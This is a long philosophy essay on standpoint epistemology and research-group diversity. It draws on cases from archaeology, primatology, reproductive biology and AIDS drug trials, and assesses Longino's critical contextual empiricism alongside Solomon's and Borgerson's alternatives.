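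Dror allows one exception. Oppressed people do have an advantage in principle when the truth of a claim depends on how something feels to them, such as the claim that a certain joke is hurtful. Vanello thinks the exception should be wider. A person who has suffered a serious wrong has to make sense of it as part of her life, which is painful in itself, and this pain is part of what makes the act wrong. She therefore understands something about the wrong itself as well as about her own feelings. This would explain why a historian's lecture cannot replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony, even if the historian knows far more about the camps.

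Vanello is persuasive about moral understanding, and does not claim that survivors have a general epistemic advantage over historians. Most research questions are not about moral understanding. A survivor does not learn from her experience how many trains ran to a camp or who ordered them.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, defends standpoint theory by separating two claims that its supporters often conflate. The first is that marginalised people, because of their social location, often have an epistemic advantage on questions about their own lives, meaning that they have more evidence than others or reason better with it. A wheelchair user, for instance, may well know more than a planner without a disability about what is wrong with a city block that has to be redesigned for disabled people. The second claim is about standpoints, which people reach through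 consciousness-raising. Toole compares consciousness-raising to medical training, since both supply concepts that help people notice things and practice in drawing conclusions from them. Someone who knows the word "colorism", for example, is more likely to see that magazines prefer light-skinned black actresses.

The comparison with training has the welcome consequence that a standpoint is open to anyone. In Toole's view, men can acquire a feminist standpoint, and being a woman doesn't guarantee having one. But we can test whether medical training works by seeing whether patients recover. Toole admits that it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint, but holds that consciousness-raising is sufficient for one. Without some independent check, it is hard to distinguish a group that has freed itself from an illusion from a group that has adopted a new one.

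### What the privileged can know

Some standpoint theorists go further and say that only the oppressed can reach the relevant standpoint. Collins wrote that black women's angle of vision was unavailable to others, and the philosopher Sharon Crasnow has described marginalisation as necessary, though not sufficient, for the advantage. If people also need the standpoint to understand important facts about oppression, then privileged people can never understand them. Tilton calls this conclusion the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and argues that it is false.

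Tilton's main evidence is a comparison of two white American feminists. In *Against Our Will* (1975), Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of controlling women, which was an important insight, but she also suggested that black men were especially likely to commit it. The black activist and philosopher Angela Davis criticised her for repeating a racist myth. Gerda Lerner, also white, had exposed the same myth three years before Brownmiller's book and explained its connection to the myth that black women were promiscuous. So being white did not make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable.

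A single case like Lerner's refutes the claim that white people cannot know such things, but it doesn't show how many of them do. Lerner also wrote that black women had seen the connection between the two myths very clearly, and early. Her example therefore also supports the weaker form of standpoint theory, which holds that the people affected tend to notice first and that others can learn from them.

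Tilton also objects on moral grounds that if privileged people could not know any better, nobody could blame them for their ignorance, and they could present their silence as humility. But Tilton accepts that learning takes work and that people easily overestimate how much they have learned. The philosopher Mariana Ortega has described white feminists who cite women of colour, speak warmly of them and still misunderstand them. Tilton replies that standpoints come in degrees, so even a modest effort to read, listen and question stereotypes brings some improvement.

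### Deference and who is in the room

If oppressed people know more about oppression, perhaps others should defer to them. Tilton and Toole define deference as adopting another person's judgement as one's own. They discuss an example from Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams, in which a non-binary person tells a colleague that whimsical pictures of mermaids and aliens on gender-neutral toilets are harmful. Pearlman and Williams think the colleague should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because members of a marginalised group have more expertise about their own experiences. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, makes clear that they regard this obligation as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

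Tilton and Toole object that deference ends the inquiry. A colleague who merely defers cannot explain what is wrong with the signs and will not recognise a similar problem elsewhere. Tilton and Toole recommend giving such testimony special weight and then asking for the reasons behind it. This seems clearly right for a research group, because members who are not allowed to question a claim cannot help to improve it.

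The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a different objection, about who receives the deference. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a call from Helen, a freelance journalist, who offered him a story because she did not know what it was like to be black. Táíwò is black, but he is also a professor whose parents came to the United States from Nigeria as skilled workers. He had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind, and he writes that if he had, they would probably not have been talking. The advantages that brought him into the conversation also made him unlike the people he was supposed to speak for.

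Universities filter people in the same way. Researchers have spent many years in education, and the people an injustice harms most are the least likely to get that far. A department therefore doesn't learn much about a poor country's slums by appointing one professor from that country. Táíwò grants that such a person may still know more than the others in the room, but he objects that a group which defers to that person may feel it has heard from the poor and stop looking for them.

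Táíwò prefers to build new institutions in which affected people and specialists work together, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and had the water tested for lead, and the results proved the agency wrong.

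Neither the residents nor the outside scientists could have done this alone. The residents could sense that something was wrong with the water, but not that it contained lead, which has no colour or smell. The outside scientists could measure lead but needed a reason to look for it and access to hundreds of kitchen taps. The agency's scientists had the same skills but lacked either the residents' information or the will to act on it.

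### Choosing members of a research group

A contingent advantage still gives a research group reason to include people from marginalised groups, but it changes how the research group should choose them. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a post by philosophers at Cardiff University, treats social location as a stand-in for the experience, incentives and contacts that help people inquire. An investigator who knows only that one person belongs to an oppressed group and another does not should ask the first about oppression. But if two people belong to the same minority and the investigator knows that only one has faced discrimination, that information matters more than the category they share.

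Suppose a team wants to know why many disabled people never claim a benefit they are entitled to. A well-paid lawyer who uses a wheelchair may know a lot about physical access but nothing about claiming the benefit. Someone who has applied and been refused is a better choice, whether or not she shares the lawyer's disability. She has dealt with only one office and one form, so the team would benefit from including several claimants with different experiences. It also needs a statistician, because no claimant can tell from her own case how common her problem is. The example supports demographic diversity only where social categories correlate with the relevant experience. It also supports the weaker of the two claims Jeong distinguished, that a subordinate background helps with some tasks within a field.

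Such an advantage is most likely when researchers are studying, at least in part, how people are treated by institutions or by one another, as in work on workplace harassment, policing, welfare, access to buildings and the use of medical care. Tilton warns against relying on intuition to decide which subjects qualify, and archaeology supports this warning. Women's position in the modern profession seems to have led some archaeologists to ask what women were doing in societies that existed thousands of years ago, a benefit few people would have predicted.

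## Assumptions that a whole field shares: four cases

The archaeologists who began to ask what women did in past societies had much the same evidence as their predecessors. Helen Longino offered an explanation of why new members might see something new in old evidence. Her argument, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), runs roughly as follows:

1. Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions.
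2. If everyone in a community shares an assumption, nobody there notices that it is an assumption, so nobody criticises it.
3. Someone who does not share the assumption can explain the same data without it, which makes it visible to the others.
4. A community with a varied membership is more likely to include such a person.

She concludes that a varied community is more likely to find and examine the assumptions it relies on.

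The distinctive claim, in a passage that Jeong quotes, is that shared assumptions "acquire an invisibility that renders them unavailable for criticism" and remain invisible until someone who does not share them offers another explanation. Read strictly, this is false. Before 1905 nearly all physicists assumed that two events which happen at the same time for one observer do so for every observer. Albert Einstein had learned the same physics as everyone else, and he found the assumption by asking how anyone could synchronise distant clocks. A defender can reply that once Einstein doubted the assumption he no longer shared it, but then the argument cannot be used to decide whom to admit to a field. A weaker version of the claim, that people rarely question what everyone around them believes, is more plausible.

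The argument depends on newcomers having different beliefs, so it directly supports cognitive diversity, and supports demographic diversity only where that brings different beliefs. An assumption may still be true after the community notices it, and if so the community should keep it.

### Chipped stones

In 1983 Longino and the biologist Ruth Doell discussed the chipped stones that archaeologists find with early human remains. Archaeologists can tell that someone chipped a stone, but seldom who used it or what for. On one account, men made such tools to kill and butcher animals, and the demands of hunting drove the evolution of human intelligence and cooperation. On a rival account, women made them to dig up roots and pound tough plants. Longino and Doell thought the stones were not enough evidence to choose between the two accounts, but that the rival account was useful because it showed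 how much the first depended on an assumption about men.

Anthropologists had never all shared that assumption. *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of the 1966 Chicago conference from which the phrase "man the hunter" comes. Most of the roughly 75 participants were men, and the resulting book included a chapter by Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster that traced much of human nature to male hunting. But Richard Lee, one of the organisers, measured what the !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari, ate and reported that plants gathered by women made up 60 to 80 per cent of their diet by weight. Another participant described women hunting among the Ainu of Japan. Lee's data were the most influential evidence against the assumption, and he was a man at the centre of the field.

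Social location mattered more in what happened next. IAI's *The myth of man the hunter* describes female graduate students who wanted to know what the women were doing while the men hunted. Some of the women who took up this question had trained under leading figures from the conference. Adrienne Zihlman was Washburn's student, and Sarah Hrdy studied with Irven DeVore, Lee's fellow organiser. Critics often published in new feminist journals such as *Signs*, which limited their effect on the rest of anthropology.

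Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues revived the dispute with *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (2023), a survey of written accounts of foraging societies. They began with 391 societies, found explicit information about hunting for 63, and counted 50 of those (79 per cent) as having women who hunt. They could tell whether the women's hunting was deliberate or opportunistic in 41 societies, and it was deliberate in 36 of them.

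*Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) found several problems with the count. Of the 63 societies, 22 were missing from the database that was supposed to be the source of the sample, and 18 of those 22 were counted as having women hunters. The survey also left out 18 societies whose hunting is well described in the database, and none of those descriptions mentions women hunting. It entered one people twice, as the !Kung and the Ju/'hoansi, and counted them as having women hunters, although one of their best-known ethnographers had written that women never take part in a !Kung hunt. The survey also gave a single report of a woman hunting the same weight as a daily habit.

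The critics recoded the same 63 societies and found that women hunted sometimes or frequently in 35 of them, but hunted large game that often in only nine. They warn that these figures should not be generalised to all foragers, because the sample is skewed. Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite an earlier estimate that women hunted in 13 of 179 societies, or about 7 per cent.

In 2024, Anderson and colleagues published a *Correction* that added page numbers and defended their broad definition of a forager. They also explained that they had excluded any society whose sources did not give the hunters' gender. That rule may have unintentionally skewed the sample. An ethnographer who assumes that hunters are men has little reason to state their gender, so the survey would exclude that society. If this happened often, the figure of 79 per cent partly reflects the assumption that the survey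 set out to test. Newcomers can also share assumptions that they don't notice, so they need critics too.

Researchers have found better evidence of how stone tools were used by examining the tools themselves. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* examines the wear on stone points from two graves in the Peruvian Andes, one a woman's and one a man's, both about 9,000 years old. Archaeologists usually accept such points as hunting gear when they lie beside a man but hesitate when they lie beside a woman. Both sets show wear typical of projectiles and knives, so both people probably hunted large animals. The wear cannot entirely rule out that mourners gave the woman tools she had never used, and it doesn't show how the much older stones that Longino and Doell discussed were used.

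Neither side of the original dispute has won outright. In their history, Venkataraman and colleagues describe a "rough consensus" that early humans ate both plants and animals and probably divided the work flexibly, with women more often collecting plants and small game and men more often pursuing large game and honey. Researchers still disagree about whether this division is millions of years old or only a few thousand. According to the University of Delaware, Sarah Lacy thinks that Stone Age groups were too small for fixed roles. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* reports that among the Hadza of Tanzania, men rarely succeed in killing large animals, and plants provide most of the food.

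This case supports Longino's argument fairly well. Women did much to expose a widespread assumption, and an archaeologist who now interprets a stone as a man's hunting tool has to argue for that interpretation. But the outcome also depended on Lee's measurements, and it was not the reversal some challengers wanted.

### Watching primates

Bueter recounts that until the 1970s, primatologists concentrated on male animals, especially their fights and rank. They assumed that competition between males held a group together and that females mattered mainly as mothers and mates. The theory of sexual selection encouraged this view. Charles Darwin had described eager males competing for choosy females, and in 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman found that the number of offspring varied more among male fruit flies than among females, which suggested that males had more to gain from competing.

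The change began when more women and feminists entered primatology. They reported that females compete with one another and mate with several partners, and that males cooperate and spend time with infants. Some also changed how primatologists worked. Jane Goodall gave her chimpanzees names, and Dian Fossey let gorillas see her and imitated their behaviour, which colleagues criticised as unscientific. Goodall had no university degree when she began, so her independence may have come as much from her lack of training as from her sex.

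In 1974 Jeanne Altmann published a paper on methods that became a standard reference. She pointed out that many observers wrote down whatever they could see, which she called ad libitum sampling. In a troop of forty baboons, two males might fight for a minute while a dozen females groom one another for an hour. The observer would record the fight but might not bother with the grooming, and after a year the notebooks would describe a society that revolves around fighting males. Altmann recommended focal sampling, in which the observer chooses an animal and a list of behaviours beforehand. The observer watches that animal for a fixed time, say ten minutes, and then moves on to the next, so quiet animals get as much attention as noisy ones.

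Focal sampling works even if nobody has noticed the assumption it corrects. This supports a view that Bueter attributes to many of the scientists who first uncovered gender bias, that such bias is simply bad science and researchers can remove it by applying ordinary standards more strictly. On this view, a field needs better methods more than it needs different people. But researchers still have to choose which animals and behaviours to list, and an observer who follows only the males in strict rotation will learn little about females. Bueter says that the method makes researchers reflect on their choices but does not guarantee an unbiased result.

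In the 1950s Japanese primatologists, nearly all of them men, learned to recognise individual macaques, followed them for years, and discovered that a young macaque's rank depends on its mother's. They differed from their Western colleagues in nationality and scientific tradition, and this was enough for them to notice female relationships. The episode supports Longino's general point about outsiders but weakens the case that women in particular had to make the discovery.

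Today, as Venkataraman and colleagues note, theories of primate society start with females and their competition for food, and treat competition between males for mates as partly a consequence. Evolutionary theory also contributed to this change. In the 1960s and 1970s, theorists such as William Hamilton and Robert Trivers began to ask what each individual gains from its behaviour, which gave every primatologist a reason to study females. Because new people, a new method and a new theory all arrived within about fifteen years, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

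### The egg and the sperm

In a 1991 essay, the anthropologist Emily Martin studied the language of textbooks on human reproduction. In Bueter's summary, textbooks described the male body admiringly for producing millions of sperm a day, but described the female body as shedding eggs and wasting the unfertilised ones. They portrayed the egg as waiting while the strongest sperm fought its way in. Martin argued that this stereotype also affected the science, because researchers assumed that a sperm pushes through the egg's outer coat by swimming. A sperm's forward thrust turned out to be too weak for that, and researchers then looked more closely at the molecules on the egg's surface that hold the sperm.

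In this case the new data came before the criticism. Biophysicists at Johns Hopkins University, where Martin taught, measured the sperm's thrust in the 1980s while working on contraception. In Longino's argument, outsiders challenge a field's shared assumptions, but here a measurement did. Martin noticed that the stereotype survived the discovery. Some researchers went on writing as if only the sperm did anything, and others described the egg as a femme fatale who lures the sperm into a trap.

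The embryologist Paul Gross objected in 1998 that biologists had known about the egg's activity for most of the century. Ernest Everett Just, for example, had argued in the 1930s that the egg's surface takes an active part in fertilisation. If Gross is right, textbook writers held the assumption more than the field as a whole did. The assumption would still matter, since most future doctors and biologists first learn about fertilisation from a textbook, but it would not be one that nobody could see.

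Biologists now describe both the egg and the sperm as active. In 2014 researchers at the Sanger Institute in England identified and named Juno, a protein on the egg that a protein on the sperm must bind before the two cells can fuse. Sperm must also beat their tails vigorously to get through the egg's coat. Martin's essay probably did not hasten any of these findings.

Martin's sex may have made her more alert to the stereotype, but her training seems to have mattered more. Anthropologists learn to treat a culture's metaphors as evidence about that culture, and she applied that habit to biology. Women who became embryologists had learned from the same textbooks as the men. The case is therefore better evidence for cognitive diversity (here, a reader from another discipline) than for demographic diversity.

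### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the mid-1980s most researchers who tested drugs against AIDS agreed that patients in a sound trial should resemble one another, take no other drugs, follow instructions, and not know whether they were getting the drug or a placebo. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) what happened when researchers applied these rules to people who expected to die soon. During the trial of AZT, which became the first approved drug against HIV, patients reportedly tasted their capsules or had chemists analyse them, and some reportedly pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. The researchers stopped the trial early, in 1986, when 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died.

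The rules relied on the assumption that patients follow the protocol. Activists in groups such as ACT UP, which began in New York in 1987, knew that this was often false, because they or their friends were the patients. They argued that people who have to lie to get into a trial, or cheat to survive it, spoil its data, so looser rules would make trials more informative as well as kinder. Several activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue the point with specialists, and by the early 1990s they had seats on the committees that planned government trials.

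Doctors in ordinary practices in San Francisco tested inhaled pentamidine, a drug meant to prevent a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. They compared different doses and used no placebo. In 1989, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the treatment based on such community research.

The activists were sometimes wrong. They had pressed the agency to approve drugs based on immune-cell counts, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 the Concorde trial, which followed more than 1,700 infected people without symptoms in Britain, Ireland and France, found that immediate treatment with AZT raised those counts but did not improve survival over about three years. By 1994 one leading activist group was asking the agency not to approve a new drug too quickly.

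The activists' social location and values both mattered. They knew things about how patients behave that the researchers didn't, and they gave more weight to early treatment than to tidy data. But Epstein shows that researchers already disagreed about trial design, so the activists had not discovered an invisible assumption. The physician Alvan Feinstein had contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones that enroll the kinds of patients doctors ordinarily see, and in 1990 a group of statisticians published recommendations close to what the activists wanted. The activists supported one side of the dispute with new facts and a great deal of political pressure. Many of their leaders were white, well-educated gay men. Women and drug users with HIV had less influence on what the activists asked for.

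Randomised, blinded trials are still the standard. But regulators now let some patients take promising drugs outside a trial, can provisionally approve a drug based on indirect measures, and discourage researchers from excluding patients without a good reason.

Campaigners also changed who takes part in trials. Bueter describes how medical researchers usually tested treatments on men and applied the results to everyone, a practice that the women's health movement attacked from the 1960s onwards. In 1993 an American law required federally funded clinical trials to include women and analyse the results by sex. Researchers have since found that many drugs need a different dose, work less well or cause more side effects in women. As with AIDS, much of the pressure came from outside the laboratories, so both episodes support listening to outsiders. They are weaker evidence that a research team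 does better when its own members are varied.

### Successes, failures and missing cases

Writers on diversity tell these stories because the challengers turned out to be at least partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one aim of feminist epistemology is to explain why the entry of women and feminist scholars into various disciplines has generated new questions and findings. That aim presupposes that their entry was the cause, but a sceptic wants this to be established first.

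The four cases all come from fields that became more varied in their membership, and nobody has counted how often important shared assumptions were exposed in fields that did not. Suppose a historian studies a hundred research fields over thirty years. Fifty become much more varied in their membership and fifty do not. In eight of the varied fields, somebody exposes an important shared assumption. Those eight cases are evidence for diversity only if the same thing happens in fewer than eight of the uniform fields. If it also happens in eight of those, diversity made no difference.

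The stories also leave out challenges that failed. In the 1980s nearly every AIDS researcher came to accept that HIV causes AIDS. The virologist Peter Duesberg did not, and from 1987 he offered another explanation of the data, eventually blaming recreational drugs and the AIDS drug AZT. He fits Longino's description of someone who does not share an assumption and explains the evidence without it. But the assumption was true, and researchers had strong evidence for it. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, took such views seriously, and his government was slow to provide treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people had died because of the delay. The case shows that a field gains from dissent only if it can also reject dissenting views that are wrong. It does not count against demographic diversity, because Duesberg was an eminent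 insider.

One clear example, even a selected one, is enough to refute the claim that ordinary checking always finds such errors without outside help. The AIDS trials come close to providing one, since the researchers had been slow to learn what their own patients were doing. The cases also suggest that newcomers are most useful when they know something that bears directly on the assumption, as the patients did. But selected cases cannot show how often varied membership exposes an assumption, or whether it does so more often than a new instrument or a better sampling method.

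To find that out, researchers would have to choose the fields by a rule set before looking at the outcomes. They might take every branch of primatology and anthropology, note when women first made up a third of its authors, and compare how often it revised a central assumption before and after that date. Branches that remained almost entirely male would serve as controls. Judges who did not know the share of women in each branch would have to decide which assumptions were central, and they could include only those that somebody had already noticed.

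## Longino's account of objectivity through criticism

Helen Longino's theory of science, critical contextual empiricism, describes how a community can let criticism change its beliefs, as AIDS researchers eventually did, without giving in to every critic. It is empiricist because it treats observation and experiment as the strongest grounds for accepting or rejecting a theory, and contextual because it holds that what the data support depends on background assumptions.

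Conti Lorenzo (2020) explains in *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?* that Longino distinguishes two things people mean when they call science objective. They may mean that its theories describe the world accurately, or that its methods stop personal preferences from deciding which theories scientists accept. Longino concentrates on methods, because people usually trust the descriptions only if they trust the methods. But no method removes background assumptions, and some of these carry contextual values. A careful scientist working alone may be unable to tell which assumptions she holds only because they suit her.

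Longino (1990), in *Science as Social Knowledge*, treats objectivity as something that communities have to varying degrees. A community is more objective the more it allows what she calls transformative criticism, which can change what its members believe or do. On this view, a vain and stubborn professor does little harm to a field's objectivity as long as colleagues can show that he is wrong.

The philosopher Karl Popper also put criticism at the centre of science. Longino (2001), in *The Fate of Knowledge*, objects that he often treated it as pure logic, in which someone works out what a theory predicts and compares the prediction with observations. One person could do that alone. But scientists can connect a theory to data in many ways, depending on their assumptions. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but not that another assumption would have been just as reasonable.

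### Four norms for a community

Longino proposes four norms for communities, in addition to familiar standards for theories such as accuracy and consistency. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she presents these norms as conditions under which a community's consensus can count as knowledge.

The community needs public forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Journals, conferences and peer review partly serve this purpose. Longino also wants communities to encourage criticism as much as original research. Without forums, or without credit for using them, some people may know that a result is wrong while those who rely on it never find out. For example, a doctoral student who cannot repeat a famous experiment may quietly drop the project because no journal will publish the failure.

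Longino also requires uptake, which means that a community must not only tolerate criticism but change its beliefs over time in response to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by John Ioannidis and colleagues on claims that persist after being refuted. In one study, they examined articles that cited well-known early evidence that vitamin E prevents heart disease. About half of the articles from 2005 still viewed that evidence favourably, even though large trials had contradicted it.

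Critics and the people they criticise need to share some publicly recognised standards, or neither side can show the other why an objection matters. Shared standards also limit how much criticism a community has to answer. For example, astronomers need not reply to someone who rejects the Big Bang for being gloomy, since gloominess is irrelevant to every standard they accept. The standards can include aims, methods, background assumptions and ethical rules, and people can criticise any of them by appealing to others.

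The last norm is tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means that consensus must come from argument and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. In 1948 Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics, told a meeting of Soviet biologists that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several geneticists publicly gave up their views, but their agreement was not evidence about heredity because it came under political pressure. Longino calls the equality "tempered" because a person's authority on a subject can still depend on their training and record. People can also lose their equal standing, for instance by repeating an objection without addressing the replies to it.

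Longino admits that the norms are idealistic, and uses them mainly to criticise real communities. Sample (2023) argues in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* that the norms also rest on a political ideal, a form of liberalism, because any rule about who helps make knowledge distributes power. A rule with political origins may still improve research, and whether it does is an empirical question.

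### A panel on mammograms

In January 1997 the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel of twelve people whether women in their forties should have regular mammograms to detect breast cancer. Most specialists agreed that screening saved lives among women over fifty. But in trials with younger women, screening made little difference to deaths for about seven years, and the later benefit was modest and uncertain. Some experts thought this benefit was real, while others suspected it came from mammograms the women had after they turned fifty. The panel concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending screening to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself.

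The panel did well on forums, since specialists presented their evidence in public and the audience could criticise a draft of the report. Uptake is harder to judge. Many specialists attacked the draft, but the panel kept its main conclusion, and two members eventually wrote a dissent. The panel may still have taken the criticism seriously if it had good answers to the objections. Finding out would require checking how the final report dealt with each one.

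Shared standards were a weak point because, although both sides accepted randomised trials as the best evidence, they did not agree on how many false alarms and unnecessary biopsies would be acceptable to prevent one death. The answer depends on contextual values, so better data on deaths would not settle it. Value diversity on a panel can help because members who weigh these harms differently have to state the trade-offs they are making.

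The debate met Longino's norm of equality less well after the conference. In February the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to urge the National Cancer Institute's advisers to consider recommending screening for women in their forties, and in March the advisers recommended it. It is hard to know how far they were responding to arguments rather than to the vote. Their advice may still have been right. In 2024, a US expert task force on preventive medicine recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. Longino's norms are a way to judge how a community reaches its conclusions, and a community that violates them can still reach a true conclusion.

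### Communities with different standards

Even a community that meets all four norms will not criticise an assumption that every member shares. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, adds that good procedures may strengthen such an assumption, because it persists despite them. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires a claim to survive criticism from every perspective within the community, from broad justification, which also includes perspectives from outside. Broad justification is always provisional, because a later community may raise a new objection. If outsiders expose an assumption that conflicts with nothing else the members accept, the members need only hold it with less confidence, not give it up.

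Since each community has its own standards, two communities can both satisfy the norms and still accept different theories. Longino thinks such differences may be permanent when the subject is complex. For example, researchers who study how genes affect an organism's development keep the environment constant, so they learn little about its effects. Researchers who vary the environment learn little about the effects of genes. Both groups may reach correct results that nobody can combine into a single account.

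Longino recommends that people who object to a theory's social consequences develop a rival that fits the evidence equally well. She argues that this makes sense whether or not the subject needs several theories. If several theories can be correct, the rival adds to what people know. If only one can be, researchers still have to test it against the alternatives before they have reason to believe it. This gives value diversity a direct role in research, because people with different values have reasons to develop different rivals.

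Communities can also disagree about what makes a theory good. Longino compares Thomas Kuhn's list of epistemic values with one she collected from the work of feminist scientists and philosophers. Both lists include agreement with observation, but they differ on most other points.

| Traditional virtue | Feminist alternative | Reason for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with accepted theories | Novelty | Accepted theories may ignore women or treat male superiority as natural |
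| Simplicity, in the sense of few basic kinds of thing | Ontological heterogeneity: several kinds of thing with equal standing | If a theory has one standard kind, people tend to see other kinds as failed versions of it |
| Fruitfulness in producing new puzzles for research | Usefulness for human needs, and diffusion of power | Researchers should consider who will benefit from their work and who can take part in it |

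The feminist list also includes mutuality of interaction, a preference for theories in which things affect one another over theories in which a single cause controls the rest. Longino calls the virtues feminist because they help researchers notice unequal power between the sexes. She finds no evidence that women naturally prefer theories with these virtues, so greater demographic diversity doesn't guarantee that a field will adopt new standards.

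Longino's main example of a conflict between virtues comes from economics. Economists often modelled a household as if it were one person, assuming that everyone in it had the same interests as its head, usually the husband. This model is simple because it needs only one kind of decision-maker. A theory in which wives and husbands have separate interests is more complicated, but it can describe conflicts between them. She argues that its complexity would count against it only if simple theories were more likely to be true, and that we have no general reason to think the world is simple.

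Her argument is persuasive for this kind of simplicity, but there are other kinds. Statisticians fitting a curve to data have a reason to prefer simple curves that has nothing to do with politics. A curve with too many adjustable parameters will follow random errors in the data, and so predict new data badly.

Evidence later helped to settle the dispute about households. In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly gone to fathers, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. If a household acted like one person, its spending would not depend on who received the money. But Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothes had risen relative to spending on men's. Lari (2024) reports in *What counts as relevant criticism?* that models in which household members decide together have since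 become mainstream. A preference for heterogeneity gave economists a reason to take the rival theory seriously, which they then had reason to accept because of ordinary testing.

Critics who reject a community's aims are harder to accommodate. Lari shows that two of Longino's principles conflict. Communities must answer criticism of their aims, but they only have to answer criticism that is relevant to those aims. For example, some feminist economists complain that economics neglects unpaid work, such as raising children. An economist who wants only to explain markets could dismiss this complaint as irrelevant. Lari proposes that critics should accept a field's aims in debates within the field, but can appeal to the goals of science in general when debating what the field should study. Economists would then have to answer the complaint about unpaid work if it were made in the second kind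 of debate.

### Whether criticism removes bias

Longino claims only that criticism makes one person's preferences less likely to become part of public knowledge. Even this depends on who the critics are. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same procedure but different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own theoretical views. If all the reviewers in a field share the same views, peer review will tend to protect those views. If reviewers disagree, their biases favor different results, but the benefit may then come from the variety of biases, and discussion may be unnecessary.

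The philosopher Miriam Solomon defends a view of this kind in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She calls anything that influences a scientist's choice of theory a "decision vector". Some are "cold", such as familiarity with a particular set of data, and others are "hot", such as ideology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she does not think they are necessarily harmful. Someone who stubbornly defends an unpopular theory draws attention to data that only this theory explains. A community can therefore be rational even if its members are not, as long as it keeps every theory that has successes no other theory can match.

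Solomon also has a rule for distributing biases among theories that each have some success. Influences connected with evidence should favour the theories in proportion to their successes, and other influences should favour them equally. Suppose an infection theory and a diet theory of some disease are equally successful, but ambition and national pride both lead researchers towards the infection theory. Under Solomon's rule, a funding agency should pay for more work on diet. The rule doesn't require the two groups of researchers to meet, answer each other's criticism or become less biased.

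Solomon uses the history of geology to support her view. In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Geologists in southern Africa, who knew local rocks and fossils that closely match those of South America, tended to be more sympathetic to the theory than geologists in the United States. Both sides argued their case at a symposium in New York in 1926, but they did not settle the matter. Most American geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when magnetic measurements of the sea floor convinced nearly everyone. Before then, geologists impressed by their local evidence had kept the theory from being abandoned. The diversity that helped was mainly cognitive, since the geologists knew different rocks, although this was a result of where they lived.

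Longino could reply that the dispute ended because geologists compared the new measurements with both theories, and that such comparison is a form of criticism. Solomon's rule also requires someone to identify the biases and judge how successful each theory is, and these judgments rely on background assumptions. If everyone making them shares a bias, nobody will count it.

Longino would bring together experts who disagree and have them answer one another, while Solomon's view gives a reason to fund them separately and not hurry them into agreement. Solomon found that the National Institutes of Health conferences usually took place after researchers had reached a consensus, and served mainly to communicate it to doctors and the public. The mammogram panel met while experts still disagreed, and it failed to resolve their disagreement. That failure supports her doubts about settling disputes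 by discussion, although three days of talk is a poor test of criticism that may continue for decades.

### Borgerson's changes to the norms

Borgerson (2009), in *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, keeps Longino's emphasis on discussion but argues that the norms have loopholes, which particular interests have exploited in medical research. For example, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. Doctors who were free to criticise whatever they read still could not criticise trials they knew nothing about.

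Borgerson would require researchers to disclose all relevant information, including competing interests, and to submit their ideas to criticism if they want those ideas recognised as knowledge. She would let outsiders join a community's debates if they share at least one of its standards. She would replace equality of authority with a requirement that communities cultivate diverse perspectives, by which she means those of people who strongly dissent.

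Disclosure is a clear improvement and would have exposed the missing antidepressant trials. The duty to cultivate dissent is riskier. Longino forbids a community to exclude critics arbitrarily, but Borgerson asks it to support them, and when the evidence is overwhelming, the remaining dissenters may be mistaken or paid to disagree. Borgerson's proposal also concerns diversity of opinion, and people from the same social group can still disagree strongly.

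### Having a place and being believed

A community can include someone and still ignore what she says. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice about a speaker's social identity makes a listener give her less credibility than she deserves. The neurobiologist Ben Barres reported that soon after he transitioned in his forties, another scientist praised his seminar and said his work was much better than his sister's, not realizing that the "sister" was Barres before his transition. Measuring how often scientists make such judgements takes experiments, since a single remark can't show it.

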